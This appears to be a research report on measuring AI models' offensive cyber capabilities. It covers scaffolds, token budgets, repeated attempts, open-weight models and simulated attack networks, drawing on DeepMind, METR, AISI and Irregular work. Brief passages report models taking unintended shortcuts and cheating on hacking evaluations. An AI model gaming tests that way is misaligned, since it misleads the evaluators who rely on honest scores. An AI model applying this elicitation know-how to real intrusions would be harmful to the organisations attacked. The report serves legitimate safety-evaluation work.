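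DeepMind had meanwhile designed a different kind of evaluation, described in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025). The researchers started with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and picked seven typical kinds of attack, such as phishing and ransomware. They divided each attack into stages, from researching the target to stealing the data, and used incident records and expert interviews to find the stages that take attackers the most time, effort or skill. The tests concentrate on these bottlenecks, because a model that makes one of them much quicker or easier changes which attacks are practical.

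The new test had 50 unpublished puzzles covering skills that most hacking benchmarks neglect, such as avoiding detection. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11, including one of the 12 hardest. Its success rate was highest for avoiding detection, at 40%, and only about 6% for exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues ran the model in two scaffolds, their own and the puzzle supplier's, but allowed only 30 commands per puzzle.

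Later Gemini models did much better on the 12 hardest puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved six, which put it over DeepMind's alert threshold. DeepMind sets this threshold below the level it considers dangerous, to leave a safety margin in case models improve before the next round of tests. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, according to the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), although it found an unintended shortcut on two of them.

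Some of that rise may be due to elicitation. DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 30 to 50 attempts at each puzzle and earlier models 10 to 30. In Gemini 3 Pro's evaluation, the range was 10 to 200, and the agent could search the web. More attempts give a better estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve, but they make it harder to tell how much the models themselves improved.

For Gemini 3 Pro, DeepMind retired InterCode-CTF and its other older hacking tests, and added 13 puzzles that each simulate a complete multi-stage attack. The model solved none of them, which DeepMind took as confirmation that it was still below the dangerous level. This is again an inference from a failed test to a missing ability, but this time the agent had many more attempts and the tasks were much closer to a real attack.

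## METR's agent series: how much later improvement adds to a finished model

After a developer tests a model, people keep improving its performance with better prompts, better tools and sometimes further training. A low test score is reassuring only if this later work can't add much. METR's evaluation guidelines recommend a safety margin for these gains, and in 2024 METR ran an experiment to estimate how large they might be.

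### A series of agents built on GPT-4

METR built a series of increasingly capable agents on one underlying model, GPT-4, so that any difference between them came from work done after the main training run. It left out GPT-4 Turbo, which probably had a different underlying model.

The early agents in the series differed only in OpenAI's post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a model that follows instructions and uses tools. METR tested the raw version of GPT-4, the first public version and the June 2023 update. All three ran in the same scaffold, a simple loop with a command line and Python.

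METR then kept the June version and improved the scaffold in three steps:

- Native format: the agent used OpenAI's own chat and tool-calling formats.
- More tools: METR added tools for web browsing, file editing, images and structured reasoning, and made the agent more robust.
- Action selection: the agent proposed eight possible actions at every step, and a second model chose the best. This second model was a copy of GPT-4 that METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

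The test had 195 tasks, such as repairing a broken server, building a simple web service and answering hard science questions with a browser. METR had not used any of them to develop its agents. Each agent could use 500,000 tokens per task, at least ten times what METR thought an efficient solution would need, and scores had stopped rising by that point.

OpenAI's post-training raised the success rate from 5% to 30%. This gain was about as large as the one METR got by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best agent. METR's improvements then raised the success rate to 38%.

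The last 8-point gain, from 30% to 38%, was not statistically significant. Each score has a margin of error of 6 points, so if the errors were independent, the gain could be anything from zero to about 16 points. The experiment shows that METR's considerable effort didn't produce a dramatic gain, but not that better scaffolds add nothing.

Making the agent worse was easier than improving it. Two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic loop with the same model. A tester who uses a ready-made scaffold could therefore under-elicit a model without realizing it.

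### Reasons the estimate could be wrong

METR gives two reasons why its estimates might be too high. It chose tasks it expected to be about the right difficulty for its agents, and kept some groups of tasks only after seeing a GPT-4 Turbo agent succeed at some of them. This tends to exaggerate the differences between agents at that level. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so its 5% score is probably too low and the gain from post-training too large.

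The estimates might also be too low, for several reasons. Only two of the 195 tasks involved hacking, and both were very easy. OpenAI had probably already trained GPT-4 for ordinary tasks like the others, which may have left less room for improvement on those tasks than on dangerous ones. METR could train the model only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which is more limited than having the weights. It also hadn't tried some obvious methods, such as training the agent on human demonstrations.

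The last two reasons matter most for a safety margin, because someone who steals a model's weights could train it in ways METR couldn't. METR expected substantial room for improvement to remain.

### Why the hacking tests showed larger jumps

With better agents, GPT-4o solved 79 of 85 InterCode-CTF tasks, up from 26, and GPT-4 Turbo's score on Meta's buffer-overflow tasks rose from 0.02 to 1.00. These results don't conflict with the much smaller 8-point gain.

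The main difference is that METR started with a more capable agent. Meta's test gave the model no tools, and the original InterCode-CTF agent had few turns and saw little of each output. METR's basic agent could already run commands, and its token budget was so large that increasing it wouldn't have helped. METR's baseline therefore already included much of what Google and Palisade added.

The tasks also differed. Question answering and reasoning made up about 60% of METR's score, and a better tool may not help a model that doesn't know the science. In a hacking puzzle, the agent can usually tell whether it has succeeded, so it makes sense to keep trying. Google and Palisade both allowed repeated attempts, but METR's tasks didn't let agents submit several answers and get feedback on each. That restriction also kept METR from comparing its own agents with some of the stronger published ones.

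An eight-point allowance might therefore be about right for a competent agent on general tasks, but it would have been far too small for Meta's test.

### What an attacker can gain for $36

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) examine how much an attacker could improve an agent on a limited budget. The hypothetical attacker has an open model and less than $36 of computing, enough for eight hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. The attacker can change the model, the scaffold, and the number and length of attempts, but gets no help from experts or a stronger model.

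On 36 InterCode-CTF tasks, this budget was enough to raise the agent's score from a baseline of 58% by more than 40% in relative terms, which would put it above 80%. Part of the gain comes from repeated attempts, because the baseline allows only one and the improved score can allow several.

Whether an attacker can keep retrying depends on the target. Someone who has a copy of a program can attack it as often as they like, but a login page may lock the account after a few failures. Wei and colleagues therefore assess attackers who can retry separately from those who get only one try. With only one try, any improvements have to be made before the attack. These tend to need more computing, so a small compute budget achieves less.

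The model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, is old, and the tasks are school puzzles, so the 40% doesn't apply to current systems. The low cost is the more useful finding, because almost any attacker could afford it. At a minimum, Wei and colleagues want testers to increase the number and length of attempts until the score stops rising, and to show that it has stopped. METR had checked this for its token budget but not for repeated attempts.

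### Do scaffolds matter less for newer models?

Developers now train models to use tools and carry out long tasks, which could leave less for a scaffold to add. Several comparisons from 2026 test this by running the same model with different scaffolds.

The best evidence that scaffolds matter less comes from *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026), where "harness" means scaffold. The paper compares scaffolds for agents working on machine-learning problems from human competitions, with the same hardware and time limit for each scaffold. Letting the model work directly with files and a command line made by far the biggest difference. Without this access, the model could only write a script and try to fix it if it crashed.

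More elaborate scaffolds added little, and some lowered performance. Three agents that worked in parallel and could message each other earned a medal on 33% of tasks, compared with 56% for a single agent. Brilliantov and colleagues found that, with every strong model they tried, their simple agent did at least as well as the elaborate published scaffolds. One of those scaffolds did better than the simple agent only with a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, and that difference could be due to chance.

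*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compared METR's general-purpose scaffolds with commercial products people use, testing Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Claude Code and Codex are coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models, but neither gave a significantly longer time horizon than METR's scaffolds. When METR repeatedly resampled its data, Claude Code came out ahead about half the time and Codex 14.5% of the time. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed the result.

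These products may have been at a disadvantage, since people normally use them interactively. GPT-5 with Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more work, though no user was present to reply. METR also thought some extra prompting could moderately improve both products' performance.

Scaffolds can greatly change how many tokens or how much time an agent uses, even when they hardly change its success rate. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, but one scaffold used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment banking work, found that scaffolds had a modest effect on quality and a large effect on running time. A model tested on a tight token budget could therefore get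 a low score just because the tester chose a wasteful scaffold.

Other results show that the choice of scaffold still matters for success. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5's score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro differs by 9.5 points between two scaffolds, while six leading models in one standard scaffold are within 4.9 points of each other. Newer scaffolds aren't reliably better. *Don't Blame the LLM* (2026) describes a study that ran 35 successive releases of one coding scaffold with the same model. Success rates ranged from 23% to 39% with no significant upward trend, although some of that variation is probably chance because there were only 50 tasks.

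Starace's results, which include the 28-point gap for Claude Opus 4.7, suggest how to reconcile these findings. This table gives the gap between the best and worst scaffold for three Claude models, from the smallest to the largest, leaving out runs spoiled by the software fault:

| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
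| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |

As the models got stronger, the scaffold mattered less on the easier questions but not on the harder ones. Consistent with this, *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports that extra scaffolding helped the weaker of two models on every benchmark but made the stronger one worse at tasks it already did well.

A scaffold may therefore matter less when the task is easy for the model, whatever the model's generation. Scaffolds may still matter in tests for dangerous capabilities, because the tasks of most interest are the ones that models can only just do or can't yet do. However, Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode switched off, so the scaffolds may have supplied planning that the models would normally do themselves.

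There is less evidence on hacking itself. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) compares hacking scaffolds with the model held fixed and concludes that combining different scaffolds works better than using any single one. The team built the combined system it recommends, so it has an interest in that conclusion. If the conclusion is right, though, a test with one scaffold will miss some tasks that the same model could solve with another.

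### Open-weight models and Kimi K3

A company that keeps its model's weights private can retest the model when a better scaffold appears, and can add safeguards or withdraw the model if the result is worrying. Once it publishes the weights, it permanently loses these options. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, notes that people can remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them. A test before release therefore has to allow for everything outsiders might later do to the model, including the kinds of training that METR couldn't try on GPT-4.

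Further training doesn't always make a model better at hacking. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) compares two models that other developers had trained from the same Qwen model, mainly for coding. On a university-level set of hacking puzzles, the original scored 19.68%, one new version scored 23.40%, and the other scored 4.79%. Training aimed at hacking is more likely to work, as it did when Zhuo and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on records of solved puzzles. Even if some versions turn out worse, an attacker can try several and keep the best.

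Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a recent example. The British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on July 23, 2026, a week after Moonshot made the model available and before the planned release of its weights. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released them under a custom licence.

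The agencies tested whether K3 could write exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. K3 scored 32%, ahead of the 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

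The other test was a cyber range, a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps. With up to 100 million tokens per attempt, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of its 10 attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it initial access and told it to.

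To an attacker who can tolerate nine failures, that one success matters more than the average. But the simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones. It had no active defenders or defensive software, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and its designers had built in a route through it.

UK AISI and CAISI call their results preliminary. They ran only some of their usual hacking tests because of how K3 was hosted. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability is based only on the exploit tasks, so it is less certain than their estimates for other models. They also tested K3 before outsiders could modify it.

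It is hard to say how much those outsiders could add. UK AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. It said its set-up probably underestimated them slightly, because it hadn't tried to optimise their performance. It also couldn't tell whether a model that stalled partway through the simulated attack lacked a hacking skill or had trouble sustaining a long task. This matters because a better scaffold seems more likely to fix the second problem.

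In October 2026, within about three months of K3, Moonshot announced an improved model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its post-training, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). Moonshot had removed hacking-related data from the training to limit the model's hacking ability. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that this lowered its score on the company's hacking benchmark to 81.0%, from 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions. Even so, K3.1 Pro was better at hacking than K3. Moonshot's own post-training had therefore already made the July assessment out of date as a guide to what K3's base model could do. The developer's post-training had also produced the largest gain in METR's experiment.

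## The AI Security Institute's token-budget experiments

METR's GPT-4 agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens per task, which was normal for agents of the time. They lost track of long jobs or couldn't recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly prolonged failed attempts.

By late 2025 this had changed, at least for hacking. The AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, each gave agents much larger budgets than usual on some of their private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that recent models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allowed. Models from before November 2025 also gained from the extra budget, but less.

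Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million, already a generous limit, would have recorded that the models could not solve those tasks.

Each doubling of the token budget raised the agents' success rate in AISI's tests by roughly the same number of percentage points. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is a 20-fold increase, so if this pattern held, a second gain of the same size would take a billion tokens. AISI had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely, and it couldn't say how much of the effect came from the scaffold. But when it compared old and new models in the same type of scaffold, the new ones still gained more from larger budgets.

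### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

The March results covered only hacking. In June 2026, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues looked for the same effect in mathematics, medicine, software engineering and general expert knowledge (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). They tested three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). All six ran in the same plain ReAct scaffold, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt.

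These budgets allow less work than their size suggests, because they count everything the model reads as well as what it writes, and an agent re-reads the record of its work at every step. On the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, 250 turns use about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 per turn.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, up to 200,000 tokens for some of these models. When an agent's record passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older steps with a summary the model had written. This technique, called context compaction, lets an attempt run far past the limit, but the summary may omit something the agent needs later.

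Agents could also submit up to 999 answers in a single attempt. After each answer, a prompt suggested either refining it or trying a substantially different approach. Every model had ten attempts at each task. In five, the agent learned whether each answer was right, and the attempt ended once one was. In the other five, it saw only a message that its answer had been saved. A second model checked for pointless loops and ended the attempt if three or more answers in a row meant the same thing.

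For hacking, McFadyen and colleagues reused existing AISI results. Ten models tried 71 capture-the-flag tasks with up to 50 million tokens, and five tried The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated company network, with up to 100 million. All of these agents found out when they had succeeded.

### Drawing a capability curve and testing whether it is flat

To draw a capability curve, testers record two numbers for each attempt i: its final score s_i, and the number of tokens κ_i that the agent had used when it first reached that score. The attempt's contribution at a budget of t tokens is then

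S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

The curve is the average of S_i(t) over all attempts, so one set of long attempts is enough to estimate the score at every smaller budget. The estimates may be slightly off, because an agent that knew it had only a small budget might have worked differently.

If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the final score is only a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues check this by comparing the score y at the cap with the score at half the cap:

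g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log10(2)

Dividing by log10(2), which is about 0.3, converts the gain from the last doubling into a gain per tenfold increase. A model that went from 60% to 61% over the last doubling would have a g of about 3.3 points. McFadyen and colleagues count a g below 1 point as weak growth and treat the curve as having plateaued.

A gain of 0.3 points over the last doubling is therefore enough to count as still rising, and when there are few tasks, one or two late successes can produce it. On the hacking puzzles, each model had 71 × 5 = 355 attempts, so one success adds 0.28 points, and two successes in the second half of the budget push g above 1. On FrontierMath, where the study used 12 problems, one late success is enough. This low threshold errs on the side of safety because it makes testers slow to conclude that they have found a model's limit, but a score that counts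 as "still rising" may have little left to gain.

### Where extra tokens helped

By this test, all ten models were still improving on the hacking puzzles at 50 million tokens. Three of the five models on The Last Ones were also still improving. The other two were the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, which levelled off at a high score.

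On the other benchmarks, the benefit varied enormously. This table gives the average gain from raising the budget from the top of its usual range to the study's cap:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's cap (tokens) | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
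| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The two large gains are averages, and the ± figures show that the gains varied widely between models. The FrontierMath result is also uncertain, because 11.7 points on 12 problems amounts to between one and two more problems solved, and some of the public problems may have been in newer models' training data.

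The gains on the two coding benchmarks are small mostly because the models already scored high with small token budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 summary of this work, reports a gain of about 25% on these benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the cap. HealthBench is the real exception, because every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

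AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work. An agent can run code or try an exploit, see what went wrong and continue from there, but it can't test a medical answer this way.

The stopping rule may also have flattened some of the curves. Without feedback, 92% to 100% of attempts on every benchmark except TerminalBench ended because the agent was repeating itself. These agents seldom ran out of tokens, so a larger budget alone would have changed little, but a scaffold that was better at getting them to try something new might have helped. McFadyen and colleagues therefore treat their results as a conservative lower bound.

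Scores also depend on whether the agent uses its tokens on one long attempt or several short ones. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total budget among ten attempts, the average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath it rose by only 3 points, and three of the newer models did worse than with a single long attempt. Google and Palisade got much of their improvement in 2024 by giving agents several fresh starts. Newer models benefit less from fresh starts, so a tester who allows many short attempts may still miss capabilities that one long attempt would reveal.

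Other researchers have found similar effects. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) raised TerminalBench's time limits by up to 32 times and found that the time limit caused most of the gap between scaffolds. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that agents kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but that at large budgets each tenfold increase added less than the one before. The steady gain per doubling that AISI found may therefore not hold far beyond the budgets it tested.

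Readers often can't tell where on the curve a published score lies. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that report results on these benchmarks, including developers' reports and public leaderboards, and 42 gave no token budget. Those 42 included AISI's own 2024 reports on OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model's curve can be higher for several reasons, which McFadyen and colleagues separate:

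- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent attempts. Requiring two successes rules out a single lucky one.
- Reliability is how often the model succeeds on the tasks within its reach.
- Efficiency is how few tokens it writes to solve them.

Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, were more reliable on all except HealthBench, and were more efficient on four. The analysis left out The Last Ones because it is a single task.

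The hacking puzzles show all of these changes clearly. The oldest model tested on them was OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, and the newest was Mythos Preview, from April 2026. In the fitted trend for a puzzle of average difficulty, reach rises by about 49 percentage points over that year, reliability rises by about 22, and the number of tokens written per solution falls to about a quarter of its starting level. Part of that drop could arise because the models solved different sets of puzzles, but on the 27 puzzles that every model could solve, tokens per solution still fall to about 40% of the starting level.

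These components have different consequences for security. Greater reach makes new attacks possible, while reliability matters most to an attacker who gets only one try. Better efficiency lets someone with less money do what previously took a large budget.

However, AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. An attacker can use the older model for those tasks, so testing only the latest model may miss some dangerous capabilities.

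### What the budget does to time horizons

AISI also tracks models' time horizons for hacking at an 80% success rate. In February 2026, it estimated that with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models' horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increases the best models' time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. For one recent model, it rises from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours.

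Progress also looks faster with a larger token budget. Across models from the preceding year, AISI's fitted trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. For example, if horizons doubled every four months at the smaller budget, they would double every two and a half months at the larger one.

The direction of these effects is much more certain than the exact figures. The longest task in the suite would take an expert 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation. Only six tasks would take eight hours or more, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

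Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens, which is hard to reconcile with a horizon of about 2 hours for the best models at that budget. The horizon comes from a curve fitted to the whole suite, so failures on shorter tasks can lower it, and the two AISI publications may have fitted the curve differently. Six tasks are too few to resolve the discrepancy.

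AISI knows that the 2.5-million-token cap understates what the models can do, but keeps it for its long-running trend so that models from different years can be compared. The suite is close to saturation, and without the cap the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The capped results are a reasonable way to track progress, but treating them as a measure of danger would underestimate the models.

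*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a separate analysis, found a comparable effect. GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours after it retried its failed tasks with 10 million tokens. Because it retried only those tasks, some of the increase may come from the second attempt rather than the larger budget.

### Why a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first

Longer tasks need more tokens. For 78 of its own hacking puzzles and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI plotted the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve the task against the time a skilled person would need. The relationship is roughly

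tokens needed = c × (human time)^b, with b between 0.7 and 1.0

where c is a constant. An eight-hour task therefore needs about four to eight times as many tokens as a one-hour task. The plot uses the cheapest success for each task, so the pattern isn't just a result of agents wasting more tokens on long jobs.

AISI estimates that a task that takes a person a minute needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. These figures are only a rough guide, because they grow faster than the formula predicts. Individual tasks also vary a lot around the trend, which AISI has checked only for hacking and software.

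A token budget that is large enough for a short task may be too small for a long one. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take an expert 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, agents rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used as many as a billion tokens there on work that would take an engineer weeks.

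This also helps explain why a small budget makes progress look slower. The cap has little effect on an older model, which fails the long tasks at any budget, but it stops a newer model from solving many of them that it otherwise could.

Tokens aren't the only limit, though. According to the formula, a budget 20 times larger should cover tasks at least 20 times as long. The best models' horizon grew only about sevenfold, so many of the longer tasks must have been too hard for other reasons.

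### Cost per success

Testers need a way to decide when a larger budget is worth the money. Irregular proposed measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each attempt costs $4 and one in five succeeds, a success costs $20.

This cost usually falls and then rises as the budget grows. With a very small budget, almost every attempt fails, so the few successes are expensive. A larger budget lets more attempts finish, but beyond some point, most of the extra money goes on attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular both saw this pattern on their harder tasks, and AISI suggests looking for the point where the cost is lowest when choosing a budget.

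Choosing the token budget with the lowest cost per success works better for some purposes than others. Suppose that raising the budget increases the average cost of an attempt from $4 to $10 and the success rate from 20% to 25%. The cost per success doubles from $20 to $40, so a tester using this method would stop at the smaller budget and report 20%. This may be a good estimate of what an attacker trying to save money would achieve. But a tester who wants to rule out an ability needs to know about the additional 5 percentage points, because those successes may include the hardest tasks.

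In the March tests, single attempts with AISI's limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's attempts ranged from under $1 on easy tasks to nearly $100 on a few hard ones. Repeated attempts are what make testing expensive. At $10 each, five attempts at all 71 puzzles would cost about $3,550 per model. AISI is therefore trying to predict high-budget results from cheaper runs, and to define "minimum informative budgets" below which results are not informative enough.

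### Does feedback inflate the scores?

An agent that learns whether each answer is right can keep guessing until it is. Such feedback clearly helped on Humanity's Last Exam, where the larger budget added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions, since an agent could have worked through the options. Feedback made almost no difference on FrontierMath, where the larger budget added 11.9 points with it and 11.4 without.

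Even without feedback, the scoring was generous, because an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the agent later replaced that answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models kept their correct answers.

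Allowing many submissions also gives an automatic grader more chances to accept a wrong answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues checked a sample of the grader's decisions against the judgments of two stronger models. The grader had accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers but rejected 12% of the right ones, so it was too strict overall in that sample.

Feedback is fairly realistic in hacking, because an intruder can generally tell whether a password worked or a program crashed. It is much less realistic for problems where nobody can check an answer quickly, so a high score after many corrected guesses would be weak evidence that an agent can solve them.

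Cheating is harder to dismiss, because AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. A larger token budget gives an agent more time to find either a real solution or a shortcut.

### Larger tasks or heavier spending

Inference scaling means getting better results by spending more on running a model. An agent may also use more tokens simply because a task is longer, and longer tasks take people more work too. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026), by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that people often confuse the two. Redwood proposes comparing the agent's cost with what a person would charge for the same task. If a new model completes a task twice as long for twice the money, its cost relative to a human is unchanged, and the model has just become able to do a larger job. Redwood would call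 it inference scaling only if the agent's cost rose as a fraction of the human cost.

Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 came from models handling larger tasks at similar relative cost, but its graphs illustrate the idea with made-up data. Two months earlier, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord had used real data and reached a different conclusion. His *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) used a METR chart of time horizon against spending to calculate what agents cost per hour of human work replaced. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for tasks of about 45 minutes and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks, the same as a human software engineer. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at the limit of its ability.

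Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising along with time horizons. The chart covered only a few models. METR had estimated the prices of the OpenAI models, so Ord thinks their true costs could be several times lower.

AISI's hacking results fit Redwood's account better. In AISI's formula, the fewest tokens used in a successful attempt grow at most in proportion to the time a human needs for the task. The agent's costs are also low. At Ord's rate of $120 an hour, an expert would charge $1,440 for the longest task in AISI's suite, while AISI's most expensive attempt cost under $60. The agent would still be much cheaper after several failed attempts.

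Redwood and Ord disagree about the cause, but a test with too small a budget misses the same successes whichever of them is right. Their disagreement matters more for forecasting. If Ord is right, new abilities will first appear at prices few people would pay, which gives defenders some time before those abilities become common. If Redwood is right, that delay will be short or absent. A criminal also has less reason than an employer to care about the human wage, because a criminal cares whether an attack earns back its cost.

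### What an attacker can afford

At the prices AISI reported, the hypothetical attacker with $36 in the study by Wei, Stroebl and colleagues could pay for three average attempts at 50 million tokens each. So there isn't a strong case that AISI's March tests exaggerated the practical risk by using budgets no likely attacker could pay for.

More recent attacks on simulated networks have also been cheap. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models beat its hardest network in every completed run. The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A set-up error had given the model a head start, its safeguards were off and nobody was defending the network. An attacker who had to get around safeguards or avoid detection might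 need many more attempts, so a real attack would probably cost more than $50.

The objection is stronger at a billion tokens, or when an attack needs hundreds of attempts. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that open-weight models will become somewhat less important if developers rapidly scale up the computing used to run deployed models, because people who download the weights for free still have to pay to run the model.

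A capability curve lets testers assess attackers with different budgets. They can use the left end to judge what a poorly funded criminal could do, and the right end for a government. They will need to redo the conversion from tokens to money as prices fall, because an attack that only a government can afford this year may be within a criminal's budget later.

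## The AI Security Institute's cyber ranges: from isolated tasks to simulated networks

Giving an agent more tokens can't make up for the parts of an attack that a test leaves out. AISI's hacking puzzles each give the agent one target and one goal, while a real intruder has to choose targets, link one step to the next and recover from mistakes. AISI built its cyber ranges to test whether agents can do these things. In April 2026, a model completed one of the ranges from start to finish for the first time. By December, two models had solved a much harder one in every run that finished.

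### What isolated puzzles leave out

A model can write code and analyse networks well, yet fail when it has to decide which to do first, choose between two routes or fix its own mistakes. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes this as a common pattern that short puzzles hide. A puzzle usually ends before mistakes can accumulate or a bad plan can fail.

An agent that scores 90% on isolated puzzles could be nearly useless or very dangerous in a long attack, depending on how well it recovers from failure. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time. If a single failure ends the attack, the agent completes it with probability 0.9^32, or about 3%. If the agent can notice a failed step and retry it once, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and the whole attack succeeds about 72% of the time. Real steps aren't equally hard or independent, so these figures are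 only an illustration.

Irregular concludes that tests of single tasks underestimate the risk. For a model that can't link the steps, its argument implies the opposite, because a test that hides the model's failures makes it look more dangerous than it is. Single tasks do understate the danger when a new model has become better at linking steps and the puzzles can't register the change. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives average success rates for two OpenAI models:

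| Type of test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench: multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |

The single tasks alone would have shown a modest improvement in skills the older model had nearly mastered. On the multi-stage scenarios, success more than doubled, and GPT-6 Astra solved nine of the ten long scenarios at least once.

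Irregular bases each scenario on real incidents. Its researchers identify the decisions the attackers faced, arrange them in an attack tree (a map of the possible routes and what each step requires) and build a new network to match. Some tests cover one branch of the tree, while the fullest cover a whole campaign with several routes. Monitoring software reacts to the intruder, and simulated employees vary in how cautious they are. The scenarios are private, so models can't have learned them in training. Irregular acknowledges that it still has only coarse measures of how errors build up over a long run, and that no simulation fully reproduces a real organisation's systems, defences and people.

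### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

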